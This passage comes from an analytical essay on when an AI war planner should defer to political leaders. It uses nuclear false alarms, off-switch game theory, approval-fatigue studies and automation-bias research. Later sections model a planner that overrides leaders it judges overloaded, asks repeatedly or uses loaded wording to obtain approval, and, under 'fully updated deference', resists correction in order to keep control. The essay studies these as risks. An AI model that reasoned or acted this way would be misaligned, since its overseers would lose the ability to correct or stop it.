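A faster relay would also have been dangerous. At about 10:30 Cheney received a report of another hijacked aircraft 5 to 10 miles away and again authorised fighters to shoot it down, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter.

### Waiting that paid

On 9 November 1979 US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. In Gates's account, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called Carter. In a second call the assistant put the number at 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the assistant called again to say that other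 warning systems showed no launches. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system.

Kimball (2019) places the call to Brzezinski in the June 1980 alert instead. Accounts also differ on how long the doubt lasted. Air & Space Forces Magazine says NORAD recognised and corrected the error in three minutes, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders decided against retaliation after six. A declassified memorandum in the National Security Archive, which appears to describe the same alert, says officers spotted anomalies within sixty seconds. On any of these timings, the information that resolved the doubt arrived within minutes.

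That information came from sensors. Whether the missiles were real was a question of fact, and waking Carter at once would have taken up his attention without answering it. Waiting made sense because a second source was about to report and retaliation could not be undone once ordered.

A faulty chip caused the two alerts of June 1980 by replacing zeros with twos in messages about the number of missiles launched. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, describes both. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Displays at other command centres at first showed no missiles, and the sensors never detected any. The alert lasted 33 minutes. On 6 June the fault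 recurred, crews again started their engines, and the command stood them down after 17 minutes.

The warning system also settled most questions without the president. Duty officers first assessed a doubtful signal in a missile display conference. If the doubt persisted, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers. Only a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. Four threat assessment conferences took place in that period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. A war planner could use a similar sequence for questions of fact, checking sources that were easier to consult before it interrupted leaders, but the sequence would be less useful for questions about aims.

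These cases may make waiting look better than it is, because every warning was false. If one had been real, the minutes spent checking would have been lost. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers, who seemed confused even after they had dismissed the data, could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension with the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials might have been jumpier during a political crisis or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alert. An AI war planner would mostly face its hardest questions in such a crisis.

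### Moves that keep a decision open

Starting the bombers' engines gave the crews a better chance of getting airborne before missiles hit their bases, so that the president could wait for better information about whether an attack was under way without losing the bombers. In their report, the senators defended this as a modest and prudent step, and stressed that sending the aircraft to attack would have required many further decisions by senior leaders.

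When a subordinate called about the first hijacking on 11 September 2001, an air defence general told him to scramble fighters and "get authorities later", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* recounts. The general could recall the fighters after they took off, but if he had waited for permission, they might have launched too late.

In the fleet example, a move of this kind lets the planner wait and still be able to strike at the end. The planner might put strike aircraft in the air so that they can reach the launchers even after the launchers move. At 70% confidence, this helps most when q is one third, where it raises the planner's expected value by 8, from 12 to 20. The gain is smaller at higher or lower values of q, because the planner seldom needs the extra option when leaders are almost sure to answer, and keeps it open for an answer that is unlikely to arrive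 when they are almost sure not to. Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern when their agent could give something up to gain more time. The extra time helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very high nor very low.

An eight-point gain is small compared with the harm of a wider war. If there were an 8% chance that the enemy would mistake the aircraft for the start of an attack and respond in a way leaders would score at −100, that risk would cancel out the gain. A move can be reversible for the side that makes it and still lead the other side to do something irreversible. Pulling the fleet out of missile range also gains time and looks much less like an attack, though an enemy might read it as weakness.

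The Soviet reaction to a false alert in 1979 shows that alerts could alarm the other side. US forces had launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by reports that top US leaders had not been told. The National Security Archive notes that the Soviets surely read about the incident in the American press, and that it is unclear whether their intelligence had already detected it. When journalists later asked whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction among Soviet duty officers, a US defence official would not rule it out. This is evidence of fear after the event, but it does not show that Soviet forces responded to American precautions during the alert.

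Protective moves can also begin before officers have assessed a threat and continue after they have ruled it out. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off because a threat assessment conference had begun. According to Hart and Goldwater, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In March 1980, one of several Soviet training launches seemed to threaten North America, and the emergency command aircraft near Washington began to roll in the same minute that officers convened a conference. A record in the National Security Archive shows that the conference ended five minutes later, once they knew the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

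Before the June alerts, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was under instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with what the sensors sent directly. A planner that can make protective moves on its own needs a similar check before it starts, and a way to cancel the moves as soon as the question is settled. It also needs to track their combined effect, since the agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was making a minor, reversible move each time.

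### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI could help officials judge threats under time pressure. Analysts may not be able to process satellite and radar data fast enough in a crisis, and software could combine it. It could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect that a warning comes from a faulty sensor. The alerts of 1979 and 1980 suggest how useful this could be, since officers had to compare conflicting displays by telephone. If software resolves the factual questions sooner, more time is left to ask leaders what they want. Agahi adds that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

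Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be present throughout nuclear command and communications, but that the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He says AI would greatly improve early warning. The discussion also raises the worry that better decision support might only make escalation faster and harder to follow.

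The worry is that the enemy can use AI too. Suppose an enemy needs 20 minutes to prepare an attack, and the planner's side needs 10 of them to work out what is happening. That leaves leaders 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, they have 19. But if the enemy also uses AI to cut its preparation to 10 minutes, leaders have only 9, less than they started with. Each side might also shorten its deliberations for fear that the other has already done so.

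Which argument is right depends largely on what closes the window. Faster computing doesn't change a missile's flight time, so analyzing a launch more quickly leaves more time to decide. Fuel trucks and ships don't speed up much either. But if the window closes when an enemy commander decides to act, AI on his side can shorten it. The fleet example involves both kinds of limit, since the enemy has to decide to fire and then prepare the launchers.

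Even when analysis saves some minutes, leaders get that time only if commanders use it to consult them. Commanders could instead strike sooner, and Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment gives them a reason to do so.

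## Overloaded leaders and unreliable answers

Even an answer that arrives in time may not reflect what leaders want. Leaders dealing with several emergencies at once may misread a question, forget much of the background, or say yes just to get through their work. The fleet calculations so far have left out such errors.

### How much error an answer can bear

Let e be the probability that leaders misstate their aim, saying "the fleet" when they care most about keeping the conflict from widening, or the reverse. Suppose the planner does whatever they say. At 70% confidence, there is a 0.7(1 − e) chance that leaders want the strike and say so, which is worth 60. There is a 0.3e chance that they don't want it and call for it anyway, which is worth −100. Following the answer is therefore worth:

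0.7(1 − e) × 60 + 0.3e × (−100) = 42 − 72e

Striking without asking is worth 12, so asking helps only while e, the chance that the leaders answer wrongly, is below 30/72, or about 42%. At 95% confidence, following their answer is worth 57 − 62e and striking without asking is worth 52, so the limit falls to about 8%.

| Belief that leaders put the fleet first | Error rate above which following the answer is worse than not asking |
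| --- | --- |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 1.7% |

Subtracting 2 points for the leaders' attention, as before, lowers the limit to about 39% at 70% confidence and to about 5% at 95%. Leaders might, for example, misstate their aim 3% of the time on a quiet day and 15% in the tenth hour of a crisis. A planner with 70% confidence should then ask on both occasions, but one with 95% confidence should ask only on the quiet day and strike without asking in the crisis.

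### Advice and orders

Those limits apply to a planner that must obey the answer. If the answer is only advice, the planner can ignore it, so receiving it leaves the planner no worse off, apart from the burden of asking.

Suppose the planner assigns a 95% probability to leaders putting the fleet first, and leaders answer wrongly 10% of the time. Now suppose they say they fear a wider war. Leaders who fear it and say so account for 4.5% of all cases (5% × 90%), while leaders who put the fleet first but misspeak account for 9.5% (95% × 10%). After this answer, the probability that leaders put the fleet first is still 68%, above the 62.5% at which a strike breaks even. The planner would strike after either answer, so the advice has no value.

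If the planner must obey the same answer, the answer is worth −1.2, because leaders say no in 14% of cases and each time the planner gives up a strike that it still values at 8.6. Neth's hotel assistant was in this position when it preferred to listen to Alice and then book the room anyway.

The loss of 1.2 is the planner's own estimate, and it depends on the 95% being right. If planners that report 95% are right only 80% of the time, obeying these leaders gains about 13 points over striking unasked. A government that makes its answers binding therefore loses a little if the planner's confidence is justified, but gains a good deal if the planner is overconfident.

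### Uncertainty against human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the off-switch game to humans who sometimes choose wrongly. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the machine's belief about U, the action's value to the human, is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of proposing the action over the machine's best alternative is then:

Δ = σ² E[π̇(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

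Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π̇ is its slope, or how quickly that probability rises with U. C is a correction, which happens when she overrules the machine's best guess. She does this by stopping the action if μ is positive and by allowing it if μ is negative.

The first term favours deferring. It multiplies the machine's uncertainty by the human's responsiveness, so it is large only if the machine has something to learn and her decisions track what she wants. The second term counts against deferring. It is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. If her decisions don't depend on U, the first term is zero and only this loss remains.

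The proof uses a property of the normal distribution: E[U π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π̇(U)]. The left side is the expected value of proposing. When μ is positive, acting at once has value μ, and subtracting this from both sides gives the formula.

The paper's example of an unreliable human is "noisily rational": she allows an action of value U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more noise, and she is most likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. With β at 30, she would wrongly allow the −100 strike about 3% of the time and wrongly refuse the +60 strike about 12% of the time. This model may underestimate how often overloaded leaders make serious mistakes, because someone who has misheard the question is as likely to be wrong when the stakes are high as when they are low.

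The theorem also covers other patterns of error. Suppose leaders judge a strike's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 50 points, and approve the strike if its value looks positive. For a planner with μ = 20 and σ = 70, the first term is 22.1 and the second is 8.2, so deferring gains about 14 points. For a planner with μ = 20 and σ = 20, the terms are 2.8 and 7.1, so deferring loses about 4. The second planner does worse by deferring to the same leaders because it is surer of its estimate. It stops deferring once the standard deviation of the leaders' error exceeds about 18 points, while the first planner keeps deferring until that figure reaches about 200.

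### When the planner judges its leaders

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivate the theorem with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch. The theorem takes the human's error rate as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. If the planner makes that estimate, it is deciding whether its own overseers are fit to overrule it.

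A planner that is unsure how reliable leaders are can treat a refusal as evidence that they are incompetent. Suppose it is 95% sure that leaders put the fleet first, and considers them equally likely to be alert, with a 2% error rate, or overloaded, with a 30% error rate. They tell it that they fear a wider war. Alert leaders would say this 6.8% of the time and overloaded leaders 32% of the time, so the planner raises its estimate that they are overloaded from 50% to 82%. It remains 78% sure that they put the fleet first, and it strikes. If it had known that they were alert, its confidence would have fallen to 28% and it would not have struck.

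If leaders had agreed with the planner, its estimate of the probability that they were overloaded would have fallen to 42%. The planner is applying probability correctly when it treats agreement as evidence that leaders are competent.

Leaders can also look erratic because they know something the planner doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* notes in a footnote that a robot with perfect knowledge of the human's preferences may still lack a key fact, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous. For example, a planner may not know that leaders have made the enemy a secret offer.

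### When the planner sees more than leaders do

The planner will usually know more of the facts than political leaders do, since it can read thousands of sensor reports while a minister reads one page. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models a human and a machine that each see only part of the situation. It finds that the machine may do best not to defer, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

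In their example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

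If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from a request. She refuses requests to run version 1.0, because it would be worth −1 on average, and approves requests to run version 2.0, which is worth +2 on average. The expected payoff is 1.

The assistant can instead run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. The human then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Legacy code can do little harm, so the assistant saves its requests for code that might crash the machine. A human who knows this policy can also infer from a request that the code is modern.

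Whether a machine should defer to a human depends on what each knows that the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the machine's observations add nothing to the human's, and that the machine never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. A war planner falls between these cases because it knows more about the launchers, while leaders know more about their own aims.

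If the planner could tell leaders everything it had observed before they decided, it could always defer to them without loss. But the paper also proves that limited communication can make the machine defer less often, because a short message lets the two sides coordinate on outcomes they couldn't reach before, and those outcomes may sometimes require the machine to act alone. Giving the human better information can have the same effect. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best policy is to run one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

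These results prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. They also assume a single round in which human feedback carries no penalty. The human gains, as measured by the game's payoffs, whenever the machine declines to defer. The danger comes from whatever those payoffs omit, and payoffs written for a war would omit a great deal.

### Approving out of habit

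Most of the evidence on how people answer requests from AI comes from software development. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code, often asks its user for permission before it runs a command. Over time, users stop paying close attention to the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

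Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found people more alert, but participants still approved 96 of 238 requests, or 40%, in which an agent was exceeding its task.

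A habit of saying yes has a different effect from random error. Suppose leaders always approve a strike they want but stop only a share c of the strikes they don't want. For a planner at 70%, proposing the strike is worth 12 + 30c before counting the leaders' attention, and striking unasked is worth 12, so asking never does worse on this measure. If leaders caught unwanted strikes as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, asking would gain about 4 points, compared with 30 for careful leaders. At the 5% rate it would gain 1.5, which is less than the value of the attention used.

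A planner that is 50% confident a strike is wanted would hold if it didn't ask. If it asks leaders who catch 13.6% of unwanted strikes, and strikes whenever they approve, it becomes reckless, and the expected value is −13. The planner can avoid this by treating approval as permission to strike rather than an instruction. These leaders' approval should raise its confidence only to 54%, which is too low to strike.

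Habitual approval also makes leaders' answers weaker evidence of their aims. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a planner is 70% confident that an action fits its leaders' aims, a yes from leaders who approve out of habit should raise its confidence to about 73%, but a planner that assumes leaders never err will move to 100%.

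*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when a person can watch events and step in, but it helps less with a missile strike, which may be over before anyone notices a problem.

### Automation bias and stress

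Military training may make people less willing to accept bad advice from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

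The error analysis covered trials in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, in which the AI's advice contradicted their first choice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Because the trials include both good and bad advice, these figures understate how often bad advice misled participants. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups estimates the chance of following wrong advice at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

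Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice. Cadets kept a wrong first answer despite correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. The experiment can't distinguish distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in what they saw.

The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also scored higher in practice rounds, 77% against 52%. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for the three years between the surveys. More important for a war planner, the cadets were judging a fact about an aeroplane, and the paper reports no comparable experiment on national leaders answering questions about their own aims. It calls the behavioural evidence on military automation bias limited.

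Time limits of a few seconds are also a poor substitute for the stress of a real crisis. As an example of such stress, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output in favour of their own wrong judgement. One case can't show how often stress has this effect, but it is a reason not to assume that frightened people will defer to a computer system.

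Leaders might scrutinize a reliable planner less than an erratic one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Leaders who had seen a planner be right fifty times would have good reason to check its answers less closely, and would then be poorly prepared to catch its first serious mistake.

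### How advice changes what leaders look into

Leaders can use advice sensibly and still make worse decisions because of it. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives free AI advice and then chooses how much effort to put into learning more. Advice never lowers the average quality of her final decision when there are two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three.

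Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. There is a 30% chance that the patient is low-risk, which makes treatment worth +1; a 60% chance that treatment would be harmful, which makes it worth −3; and a 10% chance that the illness is severe, which makes treatment worth +3. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. With an AI that always tells her correctly whether the illness is severe, she treats the severe cases. In the remaining cases, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, so she sends the patient home without investigating. Her decisions are then worth 0.300 on average, 17.6% less than without AI.

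She is still better off if we count the effort she saves, so her choice is reasonable. But the low-risk patients she would have found by looking are worse off. Similarly, a planner that correctly tells leaders "no attack is imminent" might end a discussion that would have uncovered a chance to negotiate.

Chen and colleagues also describe attention shifting from important distinctions to a routine one that the advice has made more likely. In their example, this lowers decision quality by only about 0.6%, so there is much less reason to worry about it.

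People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat AI advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on shared sources. Suppose a minister starts with even odds on whether an attack is coming, and an intelligence report moves her to 80%. The planner has read the same report and also estimates 80%. If she treats this as independent evidence, she moves to 94%, although the planner has given her no new evidence.

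In Amin and colleagues' model, AI advice helps when the AI and the person it advises share little evidence. When they share a moderate amount, weak AI makes people's decisions worse and stronger AI improves them. The overlap could be especially large for questions about aims, because much of what a planner knows about leaders' aims comes from the leaders. If the planner opens a question with "You appear to put the fleet first", it may be repeating what a minister said in a speech last month as though it were new analysis.

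### One queue for everyone's questions

The 2-point penalty for taking up leaders' attention is set as if each question were the only one. In a crisis, generals, diplomats, lawyers and other software will all need answers from the same few people, and each question delays the later ones.

The simplest textbook model of a queue shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose questions arrive at random and leaders answer them in order, taking ten minutes each on average, so they can answer six an hour.

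| Questions arriving per hour | Average time to an answer | Chance of an answer within 30 minutes | Total delay that one more question causes for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 78% | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 63% | 1 hour |
| 5 | 1 hour | 39% | 5 hours |

These are long-run averages, and a crisis may end before the queue reaches them. But they show why the planner should not apply the same fixed penalty to every use of leaders' attention. At three questions an hour, an extra question delays the others by 20 minutes in total. At five an hour, the total delay is five hours, spread over many decisions.

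Delay also affects whether the planner should ask at all. If it is 80% sure that leaders put the fleet first, and would lose the chance to strike by waiting, it should ask only if the chance of an answer in time is above 62.5%. With a 30-minute window, that means asking when leaders receive four questions an hour and striking without asking when they receive five. One more question an hour, even a minor one about something else, can therefore mean that leaders are not consulted about the fleet.

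Too many requests make leaders' answers worse as well as slower. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every escalation uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so asking about everything is less safe than asking more selectively. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to induce approval fatigue in the people who supervise AI agents. A military opponent might similarly use decoys and ambiguous manoeuvres to generate more questions for leaders.

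### Which questions should go up

Firms face a version of this problem whenever a worker meets something he can't solve. The economist Luis Garicano modelled how an organisation should divide up knowledge when it is hard to match each problem with someone who knows the answer. In his model, published in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the harder or more exceptional ones to specialised problem solvers. This saves the specialists' time for problems that only they can handle. According to *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, later empirical work has so far supported the importance of how organisations divide up knowledge, though that work concerns firms and trade.

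The model gives a rough quota for a war planner. If leaders can answer six questions an hour and the planner faces 60 choices an hour, it can ask leaders about one in ten, and fewer if others need answers too. It should ask the questions whose answers are worth most per minute of leaders' time.

The model also applies to what the planner should learn in advance. It makes sense for workers to master common problems because they reuse the knowledge. If a planner expects to weigh ships against escalation fifty times in a campaign, a long conversation with leaders about that trade-off could be worth the time, even if no single choice would justify it. Permission for one strike would not help with later choices in this way.

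In Garicano's model of a firm, specialists are better at hard problems, but political leaders are better only at knowing what they want. An unusually difficult technical question, such as one about a radar track, should therefore go to an analyst. Leaders should get the cases where their aims conflict or the planner has little guidance, even if the military side is simple. This arrangement fails if the planner is overconfident, because it won't detect the questions it can't answer.

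Microsoft has proposed a similar rule for ordinary software. According to the Singapore Consensus, the company told a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

### Batching and framing questions

A planner can save leaders' time by asking related questions together. If leaders need eight minutes to take in a situation and two more to answer each question about it, five separate questions take 50 minutes and a batch of five takes 18. Batching can also help the planner recognize when a set of questions is worth asking because the answers matter only in combination. But the earliest question has to wait for the others, so a planner shouldn't delay an urgent question to fill a batch.

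Some indirect evidence suggests that people examine a whole plan more carefully than its steps. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This isn't a test of batching, because a plan gives people more to disagree with and most single requests are probably harmless.

Leaders also need to be able to answer each part of a batch separately. Suppose a package contains nine actions worth +10 each and one worth −60. Leaders who can only accept or reject the whole package will rationally accept it, for a total of +30. If they could strike out the bad action, they would get +90.

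The wording of a question can change its answer. Almost anyone would be inclined to say yes to "Do you want to protect the fleet?" Suppose leaders who put the fleet first always say yes, and half of those who fear a wider war also say yes because they care about sailors too. If the planner is 70% sure that the leaders put the fleet first, following their answer is worth 27 points, 15 more than striking without asking. A question that stated both risks in one sentence and got a true answer would gain 30. The loaded wording loses half the value of asking, but still gives the planner a yes to put on record.

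Requests that hide consequences have a similar effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how coding agents handle files and found that permission requests showed commands rather than what those commands would do. It concludes that excessive, uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. A request to "Approve fire mission 12" would also leave out the consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether people can undo an action, and giving stronger warnings when they can't.

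Labels also affect how people respond to advice. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was a reasonable response to what the cadets had read, but the label did not predict whether the advice was correct, because the researchers had randomised that. A planner that labels its preferred option "high confidence" could sway leaders in the same way, even if the label is unjustified.

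Repeating a request can be as effective at getting leaders to approve a strike as wording it cleverly. If tired leaders wrongly approve an unwanted strike 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a planner that asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an AI agent, watched it try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

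A planner that shares its leaders' aims can still have a reason to steer them if it doesn't trust their judgement. Garber and colleagues also studied a human who doesn't take the machine's behaviour into account when she decides, and found cases where better information leads her to worse choices. In those cases, a machine that could choose what she sees would have a reason to show her less.

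## Why a confident planner stops asking

A planner has reason to ask leaders less when they are overloaded. The same is true as it grows more confident about their aim, even if they are rested, careful and easy to reach.

In the fleet example, the value of an answer falls from 30 at 70% confidence to 5 at 95% and 1 at 99%. If a question uses 2 points of the leaders' attention, the planner stops asking once its confidence passes 98%. It could get there quickly. Suppose leaders who put the fleet first are twice as likely to make a certain kind of remark as leaders who fear a wider war. A planner that starts at 70% reaches 97.4% after four such remarks and 98.7% after the fifth, and from then on it strikes without asking.

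### How fast the incentive fades

The off-switch game shows the same decline. Let the machine's belief about U, the action's value to the human, be a bell curve with mean 1, and let the human be rational. The machine's incentive to propose the action instead of taking it at once is then:

Δ = σ φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the belief, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

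| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action does harm | Incentive to propose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the incentive to about a twentieth, and halving it again cuts it by a further factor of more than 2,000. The incentive comes entirely from cases where the action would do harm, and a narrower curve makes those cases rarer and milder. If each proposal carried a penalty of 0.01, the machine would propose the action in the first row and act alone in the other two.

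Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in their Corollary 1 that if the machine puts all its probability on a single value of U, proposing is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then, proposing is only as good as the machine's best alternative, because the human's answer is already predictable from U. Any drawback to asking, or any chance of human error, makes the alternative better. For example, if a planner is certain that a strike is worth 60 and estimates that leaders wrongly refuse one wanted strike in a hundred, the expected value of proposing the strike is 0.6 lower than that of launching it.

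A machine can also reach this point without learning anything, if its designers have it keep only its best guess. At 70% confidence that leaders put the fleet first, such a planner would treat it as certain and value their answer at zero instead of 30. At 55% it would strike, although the strike has an expected value of −12. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more generally that when the human sometimes errs, a machine stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. They warn that standard neural networks make single predictions that leave this uncertainty out.

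A machine that learns only from orders also becomes less obedient over time. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a human who gives a robot an order each round, which the robot can follow or ignore. The robot used the orders to estimate how much she cared about each of ten measurable properties of an action, called features. In the fleet example, expected ship losses would be one feature and the risk of a wider war another. As the robot learned, it followed fewer of her orders, until it followed only those that best satisfied her preferences.

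Milli and colleagues see a benefit in a robot that sometimes disobeys. They prove that if the human is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of her serves her better than one that always obeys. The gain comes from the orders the robot ignores, so it can't provide the full gain while always obeying.

### The price of false confidence

That argument holds only if the planner's confidence matches its evidence. If all five remarks about the fleet came from one aide's script, they count as a single remark, and the planner should be 82% sure instead of 98.7%. A planner that counted them separately would value the leaders' answer at about 1 when it is worth nearly 18.

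Suppose that in a busier hour, asking lowers the expected value by 8 points. A planner is 95% confident, but its evidence supports only 70%. It estimates that an answer is worth 5 points, less than the 8 it would lose by asking, so it strikes without asking. At 70%, the strike has an expected value of 12 points, which is 22 less than the 42 − 8 = 34 points expected from asking first.

The opposite mistake does much less damage here. A planner that puts its confidence at 70% when its evidence supports 95% gives up 8 to get an answer worth 5, a net loss of 3.

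In this model, overconfidence does harm only when it stops the planner from asking a question worth asking. When asking loses the planner 8 points, it asks if its confidence is below 92%. A planner that should be 70% sure therefore loses nothing by claiming 90%, but loses 22 points by claiming 93%. Asking loses more points when leaders are busy, which lowers the threshold. On a quiet day, when asking loses only 2 points, the threshold is 98%, so overconfidence that is harmless then can stop the planner from asking when leaders are busy.

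In Remark 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The fleet figures suggest that these two failures deserve different weights when an action could start a war.

### Fully updated deference

So far the planner has stopped asking only after it became confident. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that a machine that expects to become confident later already has reason to avoid correction.

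The article describes a hypothetical AI that considers three possible aims and begins to pursue the first. Its programmers then move towards the shutdown button. If the AI believes the programmers know the right aim, it should conclude that the first is wrong and one of the other two is right.

A war planner could face the same choice if leaders tried to take a campaign out of its hands. In this illustration, a campaign that serves the true aim is worth 100 and one that serves a wrong aim is worth 0. A compromise between the two remaining aims is worth 60, whichever of them is the true one. Leaders and their staffs know the aim but are less skilled than the planner at running the campaign, so handing it over is worth 70.

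| What the planner does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Continues with the first aim | 0 |
| Commits to the second aim | 50 |
| Commits to the third aim | 50 |
| Compromises between the second and third | 60 |
| Hands the campaign to leaders | 70 |
| Keeps control, learns the aim with 90% reliability, then acts | 90 |

Without the last row, the planner hands over the campaign, and its uncertainty has made it accept correction. The last row changes that. The argument goes through these steps:

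1. The planner defers because leaders know something about the aim that it doesn't.
2. Deferring is useful only if their behaviour reflects that knowledge.
3. If their behaviour reflects it, the planner can learn the aim by watching them.
4. Once it has learned all it can, it expects to serve the aim better than they would, so it has no further reason to defer.
5. If it foresees this, it does better by its own estimate to avoid correction now, learn more, and act later.

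Arbital argues that if designers tried to block the third step by making the planner believe that it can't learn the aim from what leaders do, they would also remove its reason to defer, because leaders whose behaviour reveals nothing about the aim are no better at serving it. If no possible observation could resolve the planner's uncertainty, it would act on the average of the remaining aims as though that average were a fixed objective.

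The table leaves out the value leaders place on being obeyed. If defiance counted as −30 for them, the value of keeping control would fall to 60 and the planner would hand over the campaign. A planner with an accurate picture of its leaders would include that loss, so the argument is most dangerous when the planner has left out something they care about.

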